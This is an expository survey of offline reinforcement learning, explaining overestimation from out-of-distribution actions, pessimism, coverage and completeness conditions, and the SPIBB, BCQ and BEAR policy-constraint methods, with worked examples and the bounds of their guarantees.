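# Conservative and policy-constraint methods for offline reinforcement learning, and how far their guarantees reach

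## Learning a policy from a fixed dataset, and what a guarantee for it says

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program, called the agent, repeatedly chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new situation. The aim is a rule for choosing actions so as to collect as much reward as possible over time. Most of the field's well-known successes come from online learning, where the agent tries actions out, often millions of times in a simulator. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner must produce the rule using only a fixed dataset of past decisions and their results.

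*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) cites adaptive clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as practical reasons to learn from a fixed dataset. Accurate simulators of patients and students are hard to build, and an untrained agent's early experiments on real ones can do harm, but logs of ordinary operation often exist already. However, the learner will estimate the value of actions that nobody took, and has no way to check those estimates.

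### The decision problem and the data

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a reward $R(s,a)$ between 0 and $R_{\max}$, a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for each possible next state, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, whatever came before. A policy $\pi$ assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions. Its expected return is

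$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

so a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. No return can exceed $V_{\max}=R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as an effective horizon: with $\gamma=0.99$, rewards matter for roughly the next 100 steps.

The dataset consists of $n$ transitions $(s,a,r,s')$. The behavior policy is the policy that chose the actions, possibly a mixture of several. Theorists usually assume that each pair $(s,a)$ is drawn independently from a fixed distribution $\mu$. This assumption simplifies the statistics, but it fails for real logs because consecutive steps in a trajectory depend on each other.

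One way to estimate $J(\pi)$ from such logs is to weight each recorded trajectory by the ratio of its probability under $\pi$ to its probability under the behavior policy. This ratio is a product of per-step ratios, so the method breaks down over long horizons. Jiang and Xie illustrate this with a problem that has one state and two actions, where the behavior policy flips a fair coin. A modest dataset is enough to evaluate any policy in this problem, but a deterministic policy over 30 steps matches only about one recorded trajectory in a billion.

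Value functions get around this by using the Markov property. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. It is the only function that the Bellman operator of $\pi$ leaves unchanged:

$$(\mathcal{T}^\pi f)(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[f(s',\pi)\big],$$

where $f(s',\pi)$ is the average of $f(s',a')$ over the actions $\pi$ would take in $s'$. Replacing that average by $\max_{a'}f(s',a')$ gives the optimality operator $\mathcal{T}$. Its fixed point $Q^*$ is the Q-function of the best policy, and picking the highest-valued action in each state according to $Q^*$ recovers that policy.

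### Fitted Q-iteration and the overestimation loop

With known transition probabilities, repeated application of $\mathcal{T}$ to any starting function shrinks the largest remaining error by a factor $\gamma$ each time. Fitted Q-iteration imitates this from data. The designer chooses a function class $\mathcal{F}$, such as all linear functions of some features or all networks of one architecture. Each round is then an ordinary least-squares regression:

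$$f_k=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\ \frac1n\sum_{(s,a,r,s')}\Big(f(s,a)-r-\gamma\max_{a'}f_{k-1}(s',a')\Big)^2 .$$

The inputs are the recorded pairs, and each label is the recorded reward plus the discounted value that the previous round's function predicts at the next state. Building labels from one's own predictions is called bootstrapping. Deep Q-learning, the network-based method behind much of the field's early success in games, is essentially an incremental version of this procedure.

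The problem comes from the maximum, which runs over all actions at $s'$, including out-of-distribution actions, which the dataset rarely or never contains in that state. Suppose five actions at $s'$ are all truly worth 10 and the data contain only one of them. The regression gets that one right, but the data don't constrain its estimates for the other four, which happen to be 13, 11, 9 and 7. These errors average to zero, but the maximum is 13. With $\gamma=0.99$, the label for any recorded pair leading to $s'$ is therefore 2.97 too high.

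That pair *is* in the data, so the next regression fits the inflated label, and one round later 99% of the error passes to the states before it. If at every state some unrecorded action is valued 3 above the recorded ones, which are already inflated, the error $e$ settles where $e=0.99\,(e+3)$. This gives an error of 297 on a true value of 10.

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, put the loop as a recursion. Write $\zeta_k$ for the distance between $f_k$ and $Q^*$, and $\delta_k$ for the error that round $k$ itself commits in imitating $\mathcal{T}$. Then

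$$\zeta_k(s,a)\le\delta_k(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'}\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big].$$

Each iteration adds new errors to the discounted old errors at the next state. The regression keeps $\delta_k$ small where there are data but doesn't constrain it elsewhere, and the maximum is taken over all actions, including those the data don't cover.

An online agent that overrates an action will try it, receive a lower reward than it expected, and reduce its estimate. An offline agent can't try the action, so the overestimate remains. Recording more data from the same behavior policy doesn't help much, because that policy still avoids the same actions. Kumar and colleagues trained a standard deep algorithm on expert data from a simulated running robot and found large positive value estimates but negative actual returns. Larger datasets did not close the gap.

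Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, ran a clean early test of learning from fixed data, using a simulated hopping robot. They trained one agent online and a second, with the same algorithm, only from fixed data. In one condition, the data were everything a very exploratory agent had stored over a million steps. In another, they were a million transitions from a trained expert, and the offline agent quickly drifted to actions the expert never took. The third condition was the most telling because both agents learned side by side from the same data, generated only by the first agent's choices, and the second agent still did much worse in every trial. The second agent's value estimates were unstable or diverged in all three conditions.

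These results are several years old, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives the same explanation, that the maximum selects an action that is not in the dataset and the error then spreads backward. The experiments are better evidence that the failure occurs than of what causes it, because bootstrapping with a restricted function class can diverge even without a maximum.

### Pessimism with two arms

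The usual remedy is pessimism, which means choosing by a low estimate of value instead of a best guess, so that options the dataset covers poorly look worse. This is easiest to see in a bandit, a decision problem with one state and one decision, where the actions are called arms.

Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Arm A has a sample mean of 0.70 from 1,000 pulls. Arm B has 0.90 from 2 pulls. Hoeffding's inequality says that the mean of $N$ independent rewards lies within

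$$w=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

of the true mean with probability at least $1-\delta$. At $\delta=0.05$ per arm the half-width is about 0.043 for A and 0.96 for B.

| Arm | Pulls | Sample mean | Half-width | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.043 | 0.66 |
| B | 2 | 0.90 | 0.96 | −0.06 |

A learner that chooses by sample mean takes B, though two pulls are too few to show whether B's mean is representative or lucky. If the learner compares lower bounds instead, it takes A.

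The gain shows up in what each can promise. Write $R$ for true means, $L$ for lower bounds, $\hat a$ for the arm with the highest lower bound, and $c$ for any arm one would like to compete with. When both intervals hold, which happens with probability at least 90%,

$$R(c)-R(\hat a)\ \le\ R(c)-L(\hat a)\ \le\ R(c)-L(c)\ \le\ 2w(c).$$

The first step uses only that $L(\hat a)$ is a lower bound, and the second uses that $\hat a$ has the highest one. The resulting bound depends on the half-width of $c$, but not on that of the chosen arm or any other arm. Compared with A, the learner loses at most 0.086, however many barely tried arms there are. For a learner that picks the arm $\hat g$ with the highest sample mean, the corresponding bound is $w(c)+w(\hat g)$. Here the second term is 0.96, and choosing the highest sample mean tends to select arms for which that term is large.

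Against B, the bound on the learner's shortfall is $2\times0.96=1.92$, which is uninformative because rewards lie between 0 and 1. If B's true mean is 0.90, the pessimistic learner gives up about 0.2, and the guarantee still holds. Pessimism secures the best option that the data can support, but a better one may exist.

The contrast is greater with many arms. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) proves that for any sample size of at least 500, there is a bandit problem in which the best arm makes up at least 91% of the data, yet the learner that trusts sample means loses almost 0.3 in expectation. The lower-bound rule loses on the order of $\sqrt{\log(N|\mathcal{A}|)/N}$ in such problems, where $N$ is the number of pulls and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of arms. Copying the most-pulled arm would do even better here, but it can fail completely once the best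 arm falls below half of the data, whereas the lower-bound rule keeps its rate.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call the underlying problem spurious correlation. Each arm's estimation error has mean zero, but the choice of arm depends on the same data as the errors, so the chosen arm's error does not have mean zero.

### What a guarantee looks like

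In a problem with many steps, a typical theorem bounds the suboptimality of the learned policy $\hat\pi$, meaning the gap in expected return to a comparison policy $\pi_{\mathrm{cp}}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{cp}})-J(\hat\pi)\ \lesssim\ \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log\big(|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|/\delta\big)}{n}},$$

where $\lesssim$ hides a numerical constant, $|\mathcal{F}|$ and $|\Pi|$ count the candidate value functions and candidate policies, and $C$ measures how well the data cover what they need to cover. The classes enter only through a logarithm, which is why theorems of this kind can tolerate very large ones; for infinite classes a suitable covering number takes the place of the count. Halving the bound takes four times the data.

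For fitted Q-iteration itself, Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a loss of at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$ needs no more than about

$$n\approx\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}$$

transitions. The horizon is the expensive part. Going from $\gamma=0.9$ to $\gamma=0.99$ multiplies this figure by ten thousand. It is a worst-case upper bound, and an easy problem may need far less.

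Two facts do most of the work behind such results. The first is an exact identity. For a candidate function $f$ and a policy $\pi$, let $J_f(\pi)$ be the return that $f$ predicts, the average of $f(s_0,\pi)$ over starting states. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that $\pi$ spends on each pair. Then

$$J_f(\pi)-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[f(s,a)-(\mathcal{T}^\pi f)(s,a)\big].$$

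The quantity in brackets is the Bellman error, the amount by which $f$ differs from its own one-step update. The identity holds because the right-hand side telescopes along a trajectory of $\pi$. Step $t$ contributes $\gamma^t\big(f(s_t,a_t)-r_t-\gamma f(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big)$ in expectation, and each term $\gamma^{t+1}f(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$ cancels with the first term of the next step, leaving $f$ at the start minus the discounted rewards. The error in predicted return is therefore the Bellman error averaged over the state-action pairs the policy visits.

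The data, however, control Bellman error under $\mu$, where the behavior policy went. The second fact is a change of distribution. If $d^\pi(s,a)\le C_\pi\,\mu(s,a)$ everywhere, then the mean squared Bellman error under $d^\pi$ is at most $C_\pi$ times the one under $\mu$. Together the two facts give

$$|J_f(\pi)-J(\pi)|\ \le\ \frac{\sqrt{C_\pi}}{1-\gamma}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(f-\mathcal{T}^\pi f)^2\big]}.$$

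A good regression makes the last factor shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, and the general bound above follows.

### Coverage of one policy or of all

The smallest such constant,

$$C_\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)},$$

is the coverage coefficient of $\pi$; much of the literature says concentrability. It equals 1 when the data are exactly the policy's own visits. It is 10 if the policy spends 10% of its time on some pair that makes up 1% of the data and no pair does worse. It is infinite if the policy ever visits a pair that the data distribution leaves out. With linear value functions a gentler definition often suffices, in which the data have to cover only the directions in feature space that the policy uses.

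Single-policy coverage means that $C_\pi$ is moderate for one good comparison policy. All-policy coverage means that $\max_\pi C_\pi$ is moderate over every policy the learner might output. The difference between them is the difference between the two learners in the bandit. Apply the identity to a function $f$ and its greedy policy $\pi_f$, the one that always takes the highest-valued action, and the loss against the best policy $\pi^*$ splits in two:

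$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_f)\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi^*}}[\mathcal{T}f-f]}_{\text{underrating }\pi^*}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_f}}[f-\mathcal{T}f]}_{\text{overrating }\pi_f}\Big).$$

Controlling the first term requires data about the best policy, which seems unavoidable. The second term requires data about the learned policy, which isn't known in advance, so the analysis of plain fitted Q-iteration assumes that the data cover every policy that might be learned. A pessimistic estimate keeps $f$ below $\mathcal{T}f$, so the second term is never positive and the data no longer need to cover the learned policy. Jin and colleagues use this step to eliminate spurious correlation.

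All-policy coverage is a strong requirement. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, gives the example of Go, where almost every position is reachable under some policy, so even uniform data give a coefficient that grows with the number of positions. Chen and Jiang describe a tree of decisions in which every sequence of actions leads to a different leaf. With two actions and 30 steps there are about a billion leaves, and no data distribution can bring the coefficient below that number. If the transition probabilities have a low-rank structure of dimension $d$, however, some distribution always achieves a coefficient of at most $d$ times the number of actions. This does not guarantee that a given hospital's records are close to that distribution.

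Single-policy coverage is a much weaker assumption, and the reader of the theorem can choose which policy to compare against. If the dataset does not cover the optimal policy, the bound still holds against any decent policy that it does cover.

### A correct function class can still diverge

So far we have assumed that regression can make the Bellman error small on the data. In supervised learning, the natural condition for this is realizability, which means that the function class contains the true function, here $Q^\pi$ or $Q^*$. Realizability is too weak for bootstrapped regression, as Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed in 1996 with a two-state example.

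State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. All rewards are zero and there are no choices to make, so the true value is 0 everywhere. The function class has a single parameter $w$ and assigns the value $w$ to state 1 and $2w$ to state 2. Setting $w=0$ gives the truth exactly. Now run the fitted procedure with both states equally weighted and no sampling error at all. If the current parameter is $w_t$, both states bootstrap from state 2, both labels are $2\gamma w_t$, and the next parameter minimizes

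$$(w-2\gamma w_t)^2+(2w-2\gamma w_t)^2 .$$

The solution is $w_{t+1}=\tfrac65\gamma w_t$. For any $\gamma$ above 5/6, the estimate grows without limit unless it starts at zero. At $\gamma=0.99$, it is more than five thousand times its starting size after 50 rounds.

Almost none of the usual causes of failure are present. The data are infinite, the optimization is exact, the class is linear and contains the right answer, and the coverage coefficient is at most 2. There is no maximum over actions, so selection cannot cause overestimation. The method fails because the labels $(2\gamma w_t,\,2\gamma w_t)$ are the same in both states, while every function in the class has the form $(w,2w)$. Each regression therefore fits labels that the class cannot represent, and its error carries over into the labels for the next regression.

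Bellman completeness rules this out. It requires that for every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$, the updated function $\mathcal{T}f$ (or $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$, when evaluating a fixed policy) also lies in $\mathcal{F}$ or in a second, helper class. The true target of every regression in the sequence is then in the class being fitted.

Completeness also matters for methods that avoid the iteration and minimize Bellman error directly. The obvious training loss, the squared gap between $f(s,a)$ and $r+\gamma f(s',\pi)$, equals the squared Bellman error plus the variance of $\gamma f(s',\pi)$ across next states. Minimizing it therefore favors functions that vary little across next states where transitions are noisy. The known correction fits a second function to the same labels and subtracts its loss, which works only if the second function's class contains $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$.

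Adding functions to a class can never destroy realizability, but it can destroy completeness, because the class must also contain each new function's update. This seems odd to anyone used to supervised learning. In the two-state example, the class that contains only the zero function is complete, since the update of zero is zero. The larger class of all functions of the form $(w,2w)$ is not complete. The class of all functions on the two states is complete again, but in a problem with a huge number of states, allowing all functions brings back the burden that the function class was meant to avoid.

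How restrictive completeness is depends on the problem. In a linear MDP, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, the update of any function is also linear in those features, so completeness always holds for the class of linear functions. For classes that lump states into groups and give each group one value per action, Chen and Jiang prove that completeness holds exactly when all states in a group have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each group. Realizability requires only that they have the same optimal Q-values.

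Pessimism weakens the completeness requirement somewhat. Jiang and Xie state a single-policy guarantee that needs completeness only for the comparison policy's operator and realizability for the other candidates. Dropping completeness altogether is harder, because realizability for every policy combined with all-policy coverage is still insufficient in general. Nobody can verify completeness directly for deep networks, and using a bigger network, the usual response to a poor fit, may move the function class closer to completeness or further away.

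## Allowing only actions found in the data: SPIBB, BCQ and BEAR

The overestimation loop begins when the maximum in the Bellman operator selects an action that the data don't cover. The most direct remedy is to exclude such actions from both the learned policy and the maximum. When there are few states and actions, the learner can identify uncovered actions by counting how often each state-action pair appears in the data. A learner that uses neural networks has to estimate which actions the data cover, and the theorems don't account for errors in that estimate.

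### SPIBB: copying the behavior policy on rare pairs

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, start from a policy already in use and look for a replacement that is almost certainly not much worse. Their method, SPIBB, works in the tabular setting and assumes that the learner knows the action probabilities of the behavior policy $\pi_b$. It estimates rewards and transition probabilities by their frequencies in the data. It then sets a threshold $m$ and treats a state-action pair as rare if the data contain it fewer than $m$ times. On every rare pair, the new policy must copy the old one:

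$$\pi(a\mid s)=\pi_b(a\mid s).$$

Within this constraint, ordinary policy iteration finds the policy with the highest return in the estimated model. In each state, the probability that $\pi_b$ gives to well-counted actions all goes to the best of them. Laroche and colleagues illustrate one such step with four actions:

| Action | Estimated value | Behavior policy | Rare? | SPIBB | Relaxed variant |
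|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | yes | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | no | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | yes | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action 4 has the highest estimate, but that estimate comes from few visits, so the action's probability stays at 0.2. The relaxed variant can take rare actions less often than $\pi_b$ does, but never more often.

The safe-improvement theorem covers the strict version. Write $\hat J$ for the return in the estimated model. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

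$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ J(\pi_b)-\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|\,2^{|\mathcal{S}|}}{\delta}}+\big(\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_b)\big).$$

The last bracket is never negative, because $\pi_b$ also satisfies the constraint and $\pi$ is the best policy that does. The proof treats each well-counted action, together with any copied actions that follow it, as one longer step. If $\pi_b$ collected the data, they contain at least $m$ examples of every such step. The estimated return of any constrained policy is therefore close to its true return, and applying this to both $\pi$ and $\pi_b$ gives the bound. The bound has no coverage coefficient because the comparison policy produced the data.

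The price is in the size of $m$. If we ignore the last bracket, a loss of at most $\zeta$ requires

$$m=\frac{32V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|\,2^{|\mathcal{S}|}}{\delta}.$$

With 25 states, 4 actions, returns of at most 1, $\gamma=0.95$, $\delta=0.1$ and $\zeta=0.1$, the formula requires about 32 million visits to a state-action pair before the policy may depart from $\pi_b$ there. With 100 states it requires about 100 million. Much of the growth comes from the factor $2^{|\mathcal{S}|}$, which allows for actions that can lead to any state. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes this factor by rewriting each transition with many possible outcomes as a chain of two-way branches. The resulting requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, but at 100 states it still exceeds 10 million visits per pair.

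Researchers therefore set the threshold by hand. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), which replaces the hard cutoff with a gradual one, uses a threshold of 10 in its experiments. Laroche and colleagues try 20, among other values. At $m=20$ in the 25-state example, the square-root term is about 126, though no return in that problem exceeds 1. At such settings the theorem guarantees nothing, so the evidence for safety comes from experiments.

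In those experiments, Laroche and colleagues used a 5-by-5 grid in which a move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time. The behavior policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. They generated datasets and trained policies 100,000 times, then measured both the overall mean and the mean of the worst 1% of runs. Solving the estimated model without a constraint beat the behavior policy on average but fairly often produced very bad policies, even from large datasets. The behavior policy took some actions so rarely that even a large dataset held only one or two examples of them, and the unconstrained learner favored those that had happened to turn out well. The worst runs of strict SPIBB fell only slightly below the behavior policy, and only with a low threshold and 10 trajectories.

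The relaxed variant has no safety theorem, but it did better than the strict one in most tests. Laroche and colleagues attribute this to the behavior policy, which tends to choose better-than-average actions, so rare actions are often bad. When they collected the data with a uniformly random policy instead, the strict version did slightly better. In randomly generated problems with a poor behavior policy, unconstrained learning did best on small datasets because SPIBB copied too much of that policy.

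"Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping" also tests a neural-network version of SPIBB on a simulated helicopter with two position and two velocity coordinates. Because exact states never repeat in this task, the count of a state-action pair is replaced with a pseudo-count. Each recorded transition with the same action adds $\max(0,1-d)$ to it, where $d$ is the transition's distance from the state in question. With 10,000 to 30,000 transitions, standard deep Q-learning did worse than the behavior policy on average, and its worst 10% of runs scored as low as the task allows. The SPIBB version improved the mean at thresholds of 1 and above, and the worst 10% at 8 and above. However, a pseudo-count of 10 may come from twenty transitions half a unit away, whose outcomes could differ from those at the state itself. The theorem's error term does not account for this difference, and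 straight-line distance would be a poor measure of similarity between camera images.

### BCQ: any recorded action, then any plausible one

Fujimoto and colleagues dropped the threshold. Their tabular rule allows every action that the data contain at least once in the state at hand. With a step size $\eta$, each recorded transition $(s,a,r,s')$ in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ triggers the update

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,Q(s,a)+\eta\Big(r+\gamma\max_{a':\,(s',a')\in\mathcal{D}}Q(s',a')\Big).$$

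The theorem has two main conditions. The environment must be deterministic, meaning that an action in a given state always has the same result. The dataset must also be coherent, meaning that every recorded next state is the starting point of another recorded transition, unless the episode ends there. A dataset of complete trajectories is always coherent. Under these conditions, with suitable step sizes and endless resampling of the data, the rule converges to the best policy among those that use only recorded state-action pairs.

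In a deterministic environment, one visit to a state-action pair is enough to determine its reward and next state, so the model implied by the data is exact for every pair visited by a policy that takes only recorded actions. Coherence ensures that the policy never reaches a state without a recorded action. The theorem therefore holds without conditions on sample size or a confidence level. The learned policy does at least as well as the best recorded trajectory from the same start, and can do better by joining parts of several trajectories.

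Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that it also matches or beats the behavior policy. Strictly, this requires the data to contain every action the behavior policy might take in the states it reaches. Otherwise, the data may miss a rare, large reward that accounts for most of the behavior policy's return.

The rule does worse when outcomes are random. Suppose a state has one action worth 0.5, which appears in the data 1,000 times, and another that gives a reward of 1 with probability 10% and 0 otherwise. If the second action appears only once, and it happened to give 1, following the rule means valuing it at 1 and always choosing it. SPIBB with a threshold of 10 would leave the probability of choosing that action unchanged.

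The deep version, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), is for continuous actions such as the torques at a robot's joints. The data rarely contain the same state twice, so BCQ can't use a list of the actions recorded in each state. Instead, it trains a generative model, a conditional variational autoencoder, to compress each recorded action into a short random code and reconstruct the action from the code and the state. Given a new state and a fresh random code, the model produces an action like those recorded in similar states.

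To choose an action, BCQ draws 10 candidates from this model. A second, small network shifts each candidate by at most $\Phi$ in every coordinate, toward actions with higher estimated values. The agent takes the candidate with the highest estimated value. BCQ chooses the next action in the regression labels the same way, but there it values each candidate using two Q-networks, with a weight of 0.75 on the lower estimate and 0.25 on the higher one. Estimates of 10 and 14 give 11, below their mean of 12, so this weighting penalizes candidates on which the networks disagree.

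The method imitates the data when there is one candidate and $\Phi=0$, and approaches ordinary Q-learning as the number of candidates and $\Phi$ become large. The number of candidates matters even if the generative model is good, because the model excludes out-of-distribution actions only with some probability, not exactly as in the tabular theorem. If 1% of its samples are out-of-distribution, a set of 10 candidates has about a 10% chance of containing at least one such action, and a set of 100 has about a 63% chance. The maximum will pick that action whenever the Q-function overrates it.

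Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on simulated robots, using the three kinds of data on which the standard algorithm had failed and a fourth made of 100,000 transitions from an expert whose actions were random 30% of the time and noisy otherwise. Over five random seeds, BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the behavior policy in all four conditions, and it used the same settings throughout. Plain imitation did best on clean expert data. When they raised $\Phi$ on expert data, returns fell and the value estimates became less stable, as their explanation of the failure predicts. Slightly different settings also made the value estimates unstable in some long runs on one robot, and they suspected that the generative model had produced actions unlike those in the data.

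In a less favorable early test, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) compared several methods on data from a single behavior policy and found that the existing offline algorithms did not outperform that policy.

### BEAR: matching the support but not the probabilities

A density constraint limits how far the learned policy's action probabilities may move from those of the behavior policy, which can keep the learned policy too close to poor behavior. A support constraint only forbids actions that the behavior policy never or hardly ever takes. Suppose the behavior policy picks uniformly among ten actions, of which one is worth 10 and the others nothing, so its average is 1. If a density constraint lets at most 0.2 of the probability move, the good action can rise from 0.1 to 0.3, and the average to 3. Under a support constraint, the learned policy can always choose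 the good action and collect 10.

Kumar and colleagues built their method, bootstrapping error accumulation reduction (BEAR), on this difference. They define the allowed set $\Pi_\varepsilon$ as all policies with $\pi(a\mid s)=0$ wherever $\pi_b(a\mid s)<\varepsilon$. Their analysis covers any set $\Pi$ of allowed policies and a version of fitted Q-iteration that takes the maximum over $\Pi$. It uses three quantities:

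- $\alpha(\Pi)$ is the most that the restriction can change a one-step update of $Q^*$.
- $C(\Pi)$ is a coverage coefficient. It measures how much more often sequences of policies from $\Pi$ can visit a state than the data do.
- $\delta(s,a)$ bounds the regression error at each pair in every round.

If $V^{\pi_k}$ is the value of the policy from round $k$ and $V^*$ the optimal value, the expected gap at the start eventually satisfies

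$$\mathbb{E}\,|V^{\pi_k}-V^*|\ \le\ \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,C(\Pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\Big[\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,\delta(s,a)\Big]+\frac{\alpha(\Pi)}{1-\gamma}.$$

(The published statement omits the factor 2, which appears in the proof.) A larger set of policies is more likely to include a good one, which reduces $\alpha(\Pi)$, but it also raises $C(\Pi)$ and the error inside the maximum. At $\gamma=0.99$, the multiplier is 19,800 for the error term and 100 for $\alpha(\Pi)$. With $C(\Pi)=1$, a regression error of 0.001 everywhere can therefore add nearly 20 to the bound, while a one-step restriction loss of 0.1 adds 10.

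For the support-constrained set, a second theorem bounds the coverage coefficient. Let $f$ be the smallest share of the data at any state that the allowed policies can reach. Then

$$C(\Pi_\varepsilon)\ \le\ C(\pi_b)\Big(1+\frac{\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-\gamma)f}\Big).$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and a least-visited state that makes up 0.1% of the data, the factor is about 94,000. The true coefficient may be far smaller. In a continuous state space, $f$ is effectively zero, so the bound is infinite.

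The first theorem also requires a small regression error on every allowed action, but regression controls the average error over the actions in the data. If the root-mean-square error in a state is $e$, an action with probability $\varepsilon$ can have an error of up to $e/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or $10e$ at $\varepsilon=0.01$. Kumar and colleagues argue that deep networks are expressive enough to fit well across the whole support. They also tried weighting each transition by the inverse of its estimated action probability, which should even out the errors, and found little benefit.

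#### A kernel distance in place of support

BEAR does not compute the set $\Pi_\varepsilon$. It constrains the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of samples. Take one set of actions $x$ from the behavior policy and another set $y$ from the learned policy, and let $k$ be a kernel, a function that is near 1 for similar actions and near 0 for distant ones. Write $\bar k_{xy}$ for the average of $k$ over all pairs with one action from each set, and $\bar k_{xx}$ and $\bar k_{yy}$ for its averages over all pairs within a set. Then

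$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\bar k_{xx}+\bar k_{yy}-2\,\bar k_{xy}.$$

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two sets of actions is small when actions from different sets are about as similar as actions from the same set. BEAR trains the policy to maximize the lowest of several Q-estimates while keeping the average MMD below 0.05.

This distance is an odd choice for constraining support because, with unlimited samples and a suitable kernel, it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, which would make it a density constraint. Kumar and colleagues rely on the noise in small samples. In simulations with fewer than about ten samples, a bell-shaped distribution sometimes measured slightly closer to a uniform distribution over the same range than to a second sample from itself. Training also worked a little better with four or five samples than with ten. BEAR's support constraint is thus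 a side effect of estimating a density distance poorly from few samples, and no theorem connects it to $\Pi_\varepsilon$.

BEAR's samples from the behavior policy are also estimates. A dataset usually holds one action per state, so BEAR fits a squashed Gaussian to the recorded actions and samples from it. If drivers in the data pass an obstacle on the left and on the right equally often, a single Gaussian peaks between the two, at an action that drives into the obstacle.

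Kumar and colleagues tested BEAR with five seeds on datasets of a million transitions each, collected by a random, partly trained or fully trained policy for a simulated robot. On data from partly trained policies, BEAR clearly beat both BCQ and an unconstrained algorithm, while BCQ often did about as well as plain imitation. On random data, BCQ did poorly, but the unconstrained algorithm often did well, as did BEAR. The unconstrained algorithm's result fits the diagnosis, because a random policy leaves no action out of the data.

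They also replaced MMD with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how two probability distributions differ. On data from partly trained policies, this worked well for one robot but badly for two others, and careful tuning did not bring the results up to MMD's level. This is evidence for preferring the sampled MMD to that density constraint. It is weaker evidence for support matching itself, since nobody measured whether the learned policies stayed inside the support. BEAR's returns still sometimes declined in long training runs.

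### Estimating the support, and leaving the recorded states

Later methods defined support explicitly in terms of the behavior policy's density. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains a variational autoencoder to estimate this density and penalizes the policy according to the estimated density of its actions. It argues that divergence penalties, the subject of the next section, can fail to exclude out-of-distribution actions because they don't match the definition of support. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies its penalty only where the behavior density falls below a threshold.

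*Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that support methods depend on a pre-trained model of the behavior policy, either to estimate densities or to generate candidate actions. If the model assigns too much density to an unrecorded action, the maximum can select that action and the overestimation loop returns. If it assigns too little to a good action, the policy can no longer take that action and $\alpha(\Pi)$ grows. Both errors are most likely for rare actions, because the model has few examples of them, and the choice between support and density also matters most for these actions.

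Training only on recorded actions does not remove the problem. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) describes a method called InAC, which imitates each recorded action with the weight

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{A(s,a)}{\tau}-\log\pi_b(a\mid s)\Big).$$

Here $A(s,a)$ is the advantage, the action's expected return minus the policy's average in that state, and $\tau$ is a temperature. The second term divides by the action's frequency, so that actions aren't favored just for being common. The resulting policy is proportional to $\exp(A/\tau)$ on the support and zero elsewhere. But dividing by a probability of 0.01 multiplies an action's weight by 100, and if the model underestimates that probability as 0.001, the factor becomes 1,000.

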